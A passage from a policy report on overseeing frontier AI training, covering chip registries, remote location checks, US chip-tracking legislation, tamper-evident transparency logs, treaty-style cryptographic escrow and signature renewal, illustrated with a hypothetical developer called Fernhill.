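The links let software find contradictions that aren't visible in any single entry. If the entries for two runs list the same chip for the same week, at least one entry is wrong. A model with no recorded run, or a run with no recorded approval, should prompt a call to the developer. If Fernhill later trains M-5 further, the new model's entry links to both runs, so the regulator can add up their compute.

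The developer entry has to name the people who ultimately control a company, because a legal name can conceal them. In a Florida case that Fortune (2026) describes, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front for shipping Nvidia chips to China. Customers who rent computing must also be identified, because Ansari notes that a customer refused by one cloud provider can split the work among several. If every provider recorded the customer's developer number, the regulator could add up the computing that customer used across all of them.

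The regulator must also decide which chips count. US export rules already classify advanced accelerators, and a registry could use that classification to exclude laptops and game consoles. But O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought large numbers of gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. A sensible rule would register every data-centre accelerator individually and register any large cluster of other chips as a site.

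Small sites need entries too. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. Ten sites of that size would match the hardware in Fernhill's run. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, and point out that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

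### One chip from factory to scrap

The entry for chip C-1 should begin at the factory, with a serial number and a public key. The buyer and seller both report each sale, first from the chip's designer to a server maker and then from the server maker to Fernhill. If only one of them reports a sale, the registrar can follow up on the discrepancy. When Fernhill installs the chip, it adds the site and rack to the entry, and the chip signs a random number to show that it holds the private key matching the registered public key.

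A registry should record every transfer of a chip, because one that recorded only the first buyer would lose track of the chip when it changed hands. Prosecutors told the court that the Florida scheme sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries. The seller should therefore remain responsible for a chip until the new owner confirms receiving it.

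Broken chips generate more paperwork than sales do. While Meta was training Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators, faulty accelerators interrupted training 148 times in 54 days, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At the same rate, Fernhill's 100,000 accelerators would have about 6,100 such faults a year. Technicians can fix some of them on site, but other chips go back to the manufacturer or to a recycler. If the registrar accepted the owner's word alone, an owner could easily hide a working chip by reporting it destroyed. The registrar should close the entry only when the recycler confirms the serial number.

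At the end of each quarter, the totals should balance:

chips at the start + chips received − chips transferred − chips destroyed = chips at the end

Suppose Fernhill began with 98,000 accelerators, received 4,000, sold 1,500 and destroyed 500. It should have 100,000. If a full count finds 99,200, then 800 are missing. That is only 0.8 per cent of the total, but at 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second each, 800 chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year. This is enough to cross the approval threshold suggested for Fernhill's model, so a registry that is 99 per cent accurate may not be accurate enough for a company this size.

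An inspector can detect a gap like this without counting every chip, by picking serial numbers at random from the list and asking to see those chips. If the 800 missing chips are still on the list, a random sample of 373 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.992^373). Checking the sample takes a day or two and needs no new technology.

### Checking identity and location from a distance

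A printed serial number is easy to copy, so a remote check has to rely on the chip's private key. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server verifies the signature with the public key in the registry. The number is new each time, so an old signature won't pass. Ideally the chip generates the private key itself and never releases it, because if the factory kept copies, a single theft could expose every chip's key.

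The same exchange puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the server measures a round trip of T milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150T kilometres away. Suppose a trusted server stands 50 kilometres from Fernhill's site. The signal's round trip takes about 0.5 milliseconds through optical fibre, where light is a third slower, and the chip might need another millisecond to sign. The total of 1.5 milliseconds places the chip within 225 kilometres of the server. A round trip to a chip 2,000 kilometres away would take at least 13 milliseconds.

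A fast response shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little, because the network might be congested. Responses to several servers narrow down the area. Tim Fist, a former engineer, expects the method to locate a chip to the right country, according to TechSpot. That would be useful for export controls but much less useful for Fernhill's approval, because the regulator wants to know whether the chips are in the approved building or in an undeclared one 80 kilometres away. A physical count is better evidence for domestic approvals.

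Both checks fail if someone steals the chip's key. Another computer near the server could then answer in the chip's place, and the registry would show C-1 at its approved site after it had left the country. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue. The theft would also cast doubt on anything else the chip had signed, such as a statement about its software. If the registrar learns of the theft, it can cancel the key and send someone to find the chip. Otherwise, only a visit is likely to reveal the problem.

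Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas remote checks probably need chips with better protection against tampering. Remote checks require less access, though, and might reveal only a chip's general location. O'Gara and colleagues see them as a cheap way for honest owners to show they still have their chips.

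Some forms of chip tracking already work. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that the company tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary that supports compulsory tracking, mentions a demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia has also developed software that reports on the health and inventory of a customer's chips, but the company told Tom's Hardware that customers install it themselves. These examples suggest that checks on a cooperative owner are practical, but they provide little evidence about an owner who controls the hardware and wants to deceive the registrar.

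Foreign owners may object to having their chips checked. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator met Nvidia in July 2025 over "serious security issues", citing alleged location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's H20 chips. An international registry would have to let each side examine how the check works and what it transmits.

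### Chip tracking in US law

The Chip Security Act would require some of these checks for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). In June, its sponsor offered a revised text for the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Within a year of enactment, every covered chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that lets officials verify whether someone has illegally diverted it. Signal-delay checks would qualify, as would regular on-site inventories or statements from a reliable company that it still controls the chips.

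The June text would also let the Commerce Department record each covered chip's location and current user, and demand the information needed to keep that record. This would provide most of what a chip registry needs. However, the text exempts chips in the United States, so none of Fernhill's 100,000 accelerators would appear if its data centre were in Texas. The department also could not use the text to require a "kill switch" or changes to a chip's hardware, so it could not use it to introduce the licensed chips that some researchers have proposed.

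An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required exporters to promptly report any credible information that a chip had been moved, transferred or tampered with. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticised an early version for not saying what officials would do if someone compromised the protected part of the chip or faked its signals. The June text partly addresses this by allowing a rule that requires companies to tell the department if a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs.

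Industry accounts differ on whether the checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who used to design chips, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions. The cost is also uncertain, and Huizenga's text would require the Commerce Department to analyse it before choosing a mechanism.

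The measures may pass soon. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released a defence bill that would require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House could vote on it that week. The bill would also have the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which might produce records of who rents them as well as who owns them. Foster wants to go further in the new year with a bill requiring advanced chips to have an operating licence before they can connect.

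### What the EU and China already register

The European Union and China both have AI registries, but they built them around models and products.

| Registry | Who files | Main contents | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notifications of models with systemic risk | Developers whose models meet the 10^25 FLOP threshold | Evidence that the model meets the threshold, and any case for an exemption | A list of the models, which the Commission must publish |
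| EU database of high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses, such as hiring, before they go on the market | Provider, purpose, brief account of data and logic, countries of sale | Most entries, but not those for policing, migration and border control |
| China's algorithm filings | Online services able to influence public opinion, within ten working days of launch | Provider, type of algorithm, field of use, self-assessment | Provider, product, purpose and a short description |
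| China's generative AI filings | Services of that kind that generate content for the public | Security assessment covering training data and the model's answers | Name of the service, provider, province and filing date |

China's registries have grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China published its first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022, and by the end of March 2025 it had also accepted filings for 346 generative AI services. An agency can evidently process hundreds of filings while keeping the sensitive parts private. But the generative AI rules don't cover models that a company does not offer to the public, so Fernhill could use M-5 internally for months without filing anything.

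The EU comes closer to registering training runs, since developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents for the Commission's AI Office that include training compute, training time and energy use. Neither the EU's registries nor China's require chip serial numbers. An official could read every filing without learning whether Fernhill's 10^26 FLOP came from 50,000 or 60,000 accelerators, or what the rest of its chips were doing.

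### Late and missing entries

Clinical trials provide years of evidence on how well organisations comply when the law requires them to keep a public registry up to date. Sponsors of many US drug and device trials must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completing their main measurements. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, Lancet, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41 per cent of them on time and 64 per cent in total. The median time from completing the main measurements to reporting was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline.

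Compliance depended heavily on the sponsor. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government. They were about twelve times as high for the sponsors with the most trials as for the smallest sponsors. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where a few large companies do most of the training that matters and can afford staff to handle filings.

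Weak enforcement probably contributed to the poor reporting. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not collected any when the *Lancet* study appeared. The Food and Drug Administration issued its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021. An earlier study by Anderson and colleagues (2015), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that only 13 per cent of 13,327 trials reported within a year. Clearer rules took effect in 2017, between the two groups of trials, and may explain part of the improvement. But the studies selected trials differently, and the *Lancet* study found no further progress after July 2018.

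Refusing sponsors something they wanted worked much faster. In 2005 leading medical journals began to reject papers on unregistered trials. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714, as Zarin, Tse and Ide reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Registering a trial takes less work than reporting its results, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, it suggests that the regulator should refuse to consider Fernhill's request until its chip and site entries are up to date, rather than rely on fining it afterwards.

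The Lancet study could identify late results because all 4,209 of its trials were already in the registry. A trial that nobody registered could not lower the compliance rate, and this limitation matters even more for AI. An unregistered data centre would leave Fernhill's filing record looking perfect, and finding one takes other evidence, including physical searches.

### Protecting the registry

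Spies could use a complete registry to learn which building holds a new model's weights and when the run will finish, and saboteurs could use it to work out which site to attack to cause the longest delay. The link between an address, a particular run and its dates is more sensitive than the address alone, which may not be much of a secret because a large data centre is hard to hide. Governments also have a poor record of protecting such collections. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people.

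| Design | What one successful break-in reveals | What the regulator can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central database | Everything | All links, immediately | A single target for attackers |
| Divided custody | One part, such as chip numbers without addresses | All links, when the custodians cooperate | Slower, and one custodian can hold up the work |
| Public commitments, private contents | Very little from the regulator; one developer's records from that developer | Only the records that developers open | The regulator cannot search for contradictions |

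If custody is divided, the regulator might hold the entries for developers and runs, which list Fernhill's data centre only as S-42. A second agency would hold the table that matches S-42 to an address, and a third would hold the chips' serial numbers. Someone who broke into the regulator's system would learn that R-9 was a large run but would still have to work out where it took place. An auditor with a valid reason could ask all three agencies for the complete record. The protection is weaker if the agencies share software or a contractor.

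Public commitments, which fix each record's content without revealing it, would expose the least information but make the registry much less useful. If Fernhill and another company both registered chip C-1, their commitments would look unrelated, and nobody would notice the duplicate until both companies revealed their records.

Publishing a plain hash of each chip's serial number would reveal duplicates, but a ten-digit number has only 10 billion possible values, so a thief could test them all. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. The same chip always produces the same code, so the registrar can still find duplicates, but a thief without the key cannot test guesses. A separate agency could hold the key and calculate the codes on request.

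Divided custody seems the best basis for a domestic regulator's registry, because a registry has to be searchable to be of much use. Developers' names could be public from the start. For Fernhill's run, the public entry could give the approval number and a cryptographic commitment to the full record, while the address and chip list stay with their custodians. The regulator could publish the dates and compute total after the run ends, when they would be less useful to a saboteur.

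## Logging requests so that the record cannot be quietly changed

An official who can edit the registry could change Fernhill's entry from 50,000 accelerators to 60,000 after the run. With a transparency log, anyone who had kept a short piece of earlier evidence could prove that the edit happened, though the log would not prevent it. The technique requires few resources, and website security has partly depended on it for more than a decade.

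### Building the log

Suppose Fernhill's case produces four records. E1 is the request, which Fernhill files on 4 January 2027. E2 is an amendment, E3 is the regulator's approval, and E4 is a notice that the run started on 1 March. The log's operator hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. The hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last one is its root.

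```
            R4
          /    \
         /      \
        g        h
       / \      / \
      a   b    c   d
      |   |    |   |
      E1  E2   E3  E4

a = H(0 ‖ E1), and b, c and d likewise
g = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)
h = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)
R4 = H(1 ‖ g ‖ h)
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies this construction for logs of website certificates. Engineers usually call it RFC 9162, its number in the series published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. Each calculation starts with a 0 for a record or a 1 for a pair of hashes, so nobody can present a pair as a record.

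If anyone changes a single character of E1, then a changes, and so do g and R4. The operator signs the root together with the time and the number of records, which commits the operator to all four records and their order.

Fernhill also needs a receipt. In the website system, a receipt is only a promise that the log will add the record within a fixed period. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a June 2026 standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, requires the service to add the record before issuing a receipt, which contains proof that the record was added. An approval log can follow this stricter rule because Fernhill expects to wait weeks for a decision, whereas a website may need its certificate within seconds.

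### Two proofs

Suppose an auditor has the signed root R4 and a copy of the approval, E3. To prove that E3 is in the log, the operator supplies two hashes, d and g. The auditor then makes three calculations:

1. Hash E3 to get c.
2. Hash c with d to get h.
3. Hash g with h, and compare the result with R4.

If they match, the log contains E3 exactly as the auditor has it, because producing R4 from a different document would require breaking the hash function. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three records.

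The other proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Before the run began, the log had three records and c had no partner, so the root was R3 = H(1 ‖ g ‖ c). Suppose the regulator kept a copy of R3. When the operator publishes R4, it also supplies g, c and d. The regulator hashes g with c and checks the result against R3. It then hashes c with d to get h, hashes g with h, and checks that result against R4. If the operator had altered E1 in the meantime, matching R3 would require the old g and matching R4 would require a new one, so no single g would pass both checks.

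Both proofs stay small as the log grows because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. A million records fit in a tree of 20 levels, so an inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. With a billion records, it would need 30 hashes. A proof that one log extends another needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels.

An approval log would probably never reach a million records. At 500 cases a year with ten records each, that would take 200 years, and an auditor could keep a copy of the whole log on a laptop. The short proofs are still useful because Fernhill can use one to prove that its approval is in the log without downloading other companies' records or showing them to anyone.

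### Catching an operator who keeps two logs

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, showing the regulator one in which Fernhill requests 50,000 accelerators and the auditors another in which it requests 60,000. Each version would have its own valid root and signature, and every proof within it would work. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers could expose the operator by comparing the roots they received, but RFC 9162 doesn't define how to do so.

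Witnesses do the comparison routinely. Each witness keeps the last root it signed, and signs a new root only if the operator proves that the new log extends the old one. Auditors ignore any root without enough witness signatures, so to maintain two versions of the log, the operator would have to get some witnesses to sign both.

If the rule requires t signatures from n witnesses, two conflicting roots can both qualify only if at least 2t − n witnesses sign both. With five witnesses, that takes one dishonest witness if the rule requires three signatures, and three if it requires four. Three of five works well for approvals, which use threshold signatures, but four of five seems better for witnesses. An absent witness only delays a receipt, and the operator can try again an hour later. The witnesses should have little reason to collude, so a university, a competitor of Fernhill and a foreign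 regulator would be better than several agencies of one government.

Monitors, unlike witnesses, read the records. They download every new record, recompute the root and look for anything suspicious. Fernhill would monitor the log for requests that someone else filed in its name, and its competitors would look for approvals with unusually generous conditions.

### Which events to log

Each step in a case should produce a signed record.

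| Event | Who signs | How an auditor would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Developer | To find the original figures |
| Amendment | Developer | To add up small changes that each needed only notice |
| Decision | Regulator | To see which conditions applied, and from when |
| Refusal | Regulator | To recognise the same plan if the developer submits it again as new |
| Expiry | Regulator's software, automatically | To show that a later start had no permission |
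| Start | Developer, and the data centre's owner if the space is rented | To compare with power and workload records |
| Stop | Developer | To check which stopping condition applied and how quickly staff acted |
| Audit finding | Auditor | To show that nobody softened the finding later |

Logging requests as well as decisions also exposes a regulator that fails to answer. If Fernhill has a receipt for its request dated 4 January and the log contains no decision by the deadline, officials cannot claim that they never received the request.

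Each record should include the hash of the record it responds to. If the approval contains the hash of E1, the regulator cannot have signed it before the request existed. If the start notice contains the hash of the approval, Fernhill cannot have written the notice first and obtained permission later. The hashes establish the order of the documents even if someone's clock is wrong, but not when the accelerators started running, because Fernhill could start the run in February and send the notice in March.

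### What Certificate Transparency caught and missed

Logs of this kind have been used longest for website certificates. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, which are signed files that tie a site's name to a public key. An authority that issues one to the wrong person lets that person impersonate the site. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The attack motivated Certificate Transparency, first set out in RFC 6962, the predecessor of RFC 9162. Under this system, authorities put certificates in public logs, and site owners watch the logs for any they did not request.

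Logging had an early success in September 2015. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, logged its intention to issue a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found the entry in the logs. Symantec investigated and admitted to issuing 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google then found several more in the logs within a few minutes, according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for existing sites and 2,458 for names that nobody had registered.

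Symantec's first investigation missed most of the problem, and outsiders quickly used the logs to show that it was incomplete. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, dates the practice to 2009. At the time of the investigation, Chrome required logging only for the certificates with the strictest identity checks, and Sleevi thought wider logging might have exposed the problem sooner. Google made Symantec log all new certificates from June 2016 and demanded an outside audit, which had to check that Symantec's internal audit records were protected from tampering.

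A log is much less useful if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. All 12 appeared in public logs. Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitoring service, but it learned of the certificates only in September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) admits that its system did not raise alerts for numerical addresses, and that it had left alerts off for some of its sites because it had too many certificates to review by hand. Staff also misclassified the first two reports. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

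Receipts also go unchecked. In 2023 a log called Sabre issued receipts with the signature of a different log, which existed only for testing. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) reports that 12 of the 35 authorities that used Sabre during the incident put invalid receipts into certificates, evidently because they had never checked the signatures.

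An approval log would have far fewer records than the web, which would make it easier to monitor, but monitors might stop paying attention during long quiet periods. To test for this, the regulator could occasionally plant a false request in a developer's name and measure how long the developer takes to complain.

The web also has an advantage that AI regulators lack, because browsers enforce logging. Many reject a certificate unless it comes with receipts from at least two logs, so an authority that doesn't log its certificates soon loses its customers. Certera, a certificate vendor, reports that Chrome's rules have required authorities to log every certificate since 15 June 2026. But Fernhill owns its data centre, and its accelerators will run without a receipt. A cloud provider could refuse to start a customer's run until it sees a receipt, and chips that need a licence could eventually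 do the same. When a developer owns its hardware, regulators have to enforce logging through inspections.

### The standard for supply chains

An approval log could use an existing file format. Birkholz and colleagues describe an architecture, Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), that extends Certificate Transparency to signed statements about products. They had software in mind but designed it to work for hardware and other goods too. An issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service checks it against a published policy, adds it to the log and gives the issuer a receipt that anyone can verify offline. The policy must also be in the log, so if the regulator relaxed its rules for accepting requests, the log would record the date of the change.

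SCITT is partly finished. The architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026 as RFC 9943. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed the rules for communicating with a transparency service in the final editing queue, and one receipt format due for review on 17 December. It also listed dozens of related drafts, including some for logging AI systems' refusals, permission for AI agents' actions and the release of model weights. Anyone can submit a draft, so these drafts show interest more than agreement. A regulator could build on the architecture now, though some details will probably change.

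A receipt doesn't show that a statement is true, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. A correction is added as a new record, and the old one stays visible. An issuer can also register some statements and withhold others. Fina's certificates were discovered because Fina happened to log them, although most software that looks up internet addresses would not have required it to. If Fernhill trained a second model and logged nothing, every proof in the approval log would still be valid.

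### Logging a request without publishing it

Fernhill's request contains trade secrets, so a public log should hold only a commitment to it. Fernhill can commit to each of the request's eight fields with a separate random value, join the eight commitments in a small Merkle tree, and log the root. It can then reveal some fields and keep the others secret, whereas a single commitment to the whole document would force it to reveal everything or nothing.

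If an inspector later asks about the compute budget, Fernhill hands over that field, its random value and three hashes. The inspector recomputes the root and checks it against the log. Fernhill does not have to reveal the safety case or the list of data files. Each field needs a separate random value to keep rivals from guessing its contents.

The log would still reveal some information. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone may be able to work out the order in which a company built and uploaded its products by comparing a log with other stored data. A competitor that saw Fernhill's start notice could estimate when a new model would arrive. To reveal less, the log could identify cases by numbers that only the developer, the regulator and the auditors can interpret, and it could release new records in daily batches.

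Fernhill could also avoid disclosing a document by deliberately losing it or the random value, because nobody can open the commitment without both. The regulator should therefore require that someone other than Fernhill hold an encrypted copy, and should treat a failure to open a commitment as a breach.

### An escrow for arms-control declarations

Rival states have a harder version of this problem, because a site's location may be the most sensitive fact about it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a solution for North Korea. The United States wants a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites before it makes concessions. North Korea has good reason to refuse, because the declaration would serve as a list of targets if talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the full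 declaration at the outset and reveal it one site at a time.

With a simple list of commitments, North Korea could prove that a site was on the list but could not easily prove that a site was not on it. Philippe and colleagues therefore lay a grid over the map, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile. The grid covers six degrees of latitude and seven of longitude, which gives 6 × 7 × 60² = 151,200 points. Each point's two coordinates are written in binary and joined into an 18-digit string, which gives the point its own position in a Merkle tree. Each digit determines whether to go left or right at one level of the tree.

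Every position holds a commitment, either to a description of a site or to the statement that nothing is there. Philippe and colleagues expect 100 to 200 real sites. Nobody can tell which commitments describe sites until North Korea opens them. The root hash is short enough for a diplomat to carry into the talks on a piece of paper. Opening one position takes 18 hashes.

The description of each site has two layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, along with a hash of the inner layer. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium, and North Korea can keep it closed until shortly before an inspection. The outer layer also includes two random numbers. One comes from North Korea and prevents guessing. The other comes from the inspectors and proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. Receipts set the latest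 date at which a document could have been written.

Verification would begin with a freeze, in which North Korea would agree to stop production and leave its weapons where they were while satellites monitored movement between sites. It would then open one site, where inspectors would compare the contents with the declaration and could tag what they found. Each site that matched the declaration would give the United States more confidence that the declaration was accurate for the sites still closed. The United States would learn most by choosing sites at random, but North Korea might prefer to begin with those already known.

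The grid is most useful when the United States suspects an undeclared site. The United States names the coordinates, and North Korea must open that point. If the declaration includes the site, both sides can leave it for a later inspection. If the declaration lists nothing there, North Korea must accept a special inspection to show that the location has no forbidden activity. Leaving a site out is therefore risky from the first day. A treaty would have to limit the number of challenges, because the United States could otherwise ask about all 151,200 points and reconstruct the map. Each challenge also reveals to North Korea something about what American intelligence knows.

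Two later proposals develop the idea. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes a state that limits its missiles without a treaty partner. Public random numbers would select silos from a protected declaration, and satellites would check that those silos were empty. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A state could then prove that its declared warheads were within a limit without disclosing the individual records.

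The escrow would work well for the locations of data centres. A one-minute grid over the contiguous United States has about 5.2 million points, so opening one would take 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. The escrow would work less well for what happens inside the buildings, because Fernhill can replace one workload with another in an afternoon and rent chips in another country, while a missile site keeps its purpose for years. States would therefore have to renew their declarations often. Philippe and colleagues would have the state sign each new commitment together with a hash of the previous one, which ties the state to all its earlier declarations. But someone would still need a reason to suspect a particular place before making the first challenge.

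### Broken logs and stolen keys

Logs sometimes fail in ways that cannot be repaired. In 2021 a single bit flipped in one stored hash of Yeti2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. O'Brien (2021) explains in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that repairing the log would have required finding a record to match the damaged hash, which hash functions are designed to prevent. Chrome had to retire the log. It retired another DigiCert log in July 2025, also after errors that nobody could repair (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

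Neither failure was a disaster, because certificates carry receipts from more than one log. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) predicted that the flipped bit would have no effect on people using the web. Fernhill should likewise send every record to two logs with different operators. This would also protect Fernhill if one operator refused to accept a record.

A stolen key is more dangerous than a damaged log. In May 2020, attackers used a flaw in widely used server software to reach the signing key of another DigiCert log. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, reported that the attackers didn't seem to realise they had access to the key. DigiCert stopped the log from accepting new records, and Chrome retired it. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, notes that Chrome cannot distinguish accidents from deliberate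 misconduct, so it treats almost every log failure as deliberate.

A thief who has the log's signing key can sign a promise to log a record and put any date on it. Receipts that contain a proof are harder to abuse, because the thief would need a root that the witnesses had signed at the time. After a theft, the operator should freeze the log, publish its last good root, and enter that root as the first record of a new log with a new key.

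Fernhill could also lose its own key, or claim that someone stole it. If it can't find the key, the regulator can confirm the identity of Fernhill's officers in person and log a replacement. The old public key still verifies old signatures. A claim of theft deserves more suspicion, since it would let Fernhill disown an embarrassing request. Because Fernhill is supposed to monitor the log for records in its name, the regulator could presume that a signature is genuine unless Fernhill objects within, say, a week of the record's appearance.

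### Replacing signatures as they age

Approval records may have to serve as evidence for decades, longer than some signature schemes remain secure. RSA, one of the oldest, uses a public key that contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can calculate the private key. In a 1024-bit RSA key, this product has about 309 decimal digits.

In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to forge signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. The attacks still require substantial resources. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, estimates that one forgery takes four billion queries and that the new method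 reduces computation by a factor of 3.5. If each query has to be a request for a signature, a log that signs one root a minute would take about 7,600 years to answer four billion.

Factoring is the greater worry for old records because it needs no cooperation from the signer. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt factoring software and factored an 896-bit RSA number in ten days, a computation that would take a single graphics chip about 30 years. If a log had signed its roots with a 1024-bit key in 2005, someone who factored that key in 2030 could sign a different root, date it 2005, and produce a false history with a valid signature.

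The operator can prevent this by renewing signatures before the old scheme fails. Every year or so, it can log the latest root again under a stronger scheme, with fresh signatures from the witnesses. A later forgery then won't match the renewed copy. Laurie and colleagues do not allow a log to change its algorithms, so the operator would freeze the old log and continue in a new one.

Hash functions also become less secure over time, and replacing one takes more work. The operator has to rehash all the original documents with the new function while the old hashes can still prove that the documents are authentic. Confidential requests need new commitments, and an inspector has to confirm that they contain the same text. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two hash functions so that the result stays secure if either one does. Each side in a negotiation could then choose a function it trusts.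 They also point out that cryptographers expected the first collision in SHA-1, an older hash function, for many years before anyone found it.

Future failures may come with less warning. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the US National Security Agency to advise an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that the US agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Nobody has publicly broken 2048-bit RSA.

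The replacements can fail too. HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in it after about 60 hours of work. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the discovery roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest test version, the work needed to recover a key fell from about 2^64 operations to 2^38. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards competition.

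A new approval log should therefore put two signatures on every root, one from an established scheme and one from a post-quantum scheme, and auditors should require both. A forger would then have to break both schemes before the next renewal. Post-quantum signatures are larger, but the extra data would be negligible for a log that signs a few roots a day.

### When a blockchain helps

A blockchain is a shared list that many computers extend together under fixed rules, with no single operator. It adds very little for a domestic regulator, although its supporters often present it as the natural way to keep a record that nobody can alter. The Merkle tree already exposes changes to the log, the witnesses expose a second version of it, and a second log can accept records that the first operator refuses.

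The case for a blockchain is stronger when the parties, such as two rival states, cannot agree on who should operate the log. Even then, they could run a shared log on a handful of computers that they both control, without a cryptocurrency or anonymous participants. A blockchain also would not enforce the agreement. *Smart treaties* (2025), a study of treaties written as blockchain programs, finds that automated enforcement is hardly possible and concludes that a trusted third party would still have to arbitrate.

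A public blockchain could serve as an additional witness. Once a day, the operator could publish the approval log's latest root on Bitcoin's blockchain, which neither government controls. One of the drafts related to SCITT proposes dating records this way. The entry would show that the root existed by that day, even if someone later stole all of the operator's and witnesses' keys.

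## Finding computation that was never declared

A training run that Fernhill never logged would leave no gap in the approval log, but it would still use chip time and electricity. The natural place to start looking is an account of every hour of every registered accelerator:

registered accelerators × hours = approved runs + other declared work + idle time

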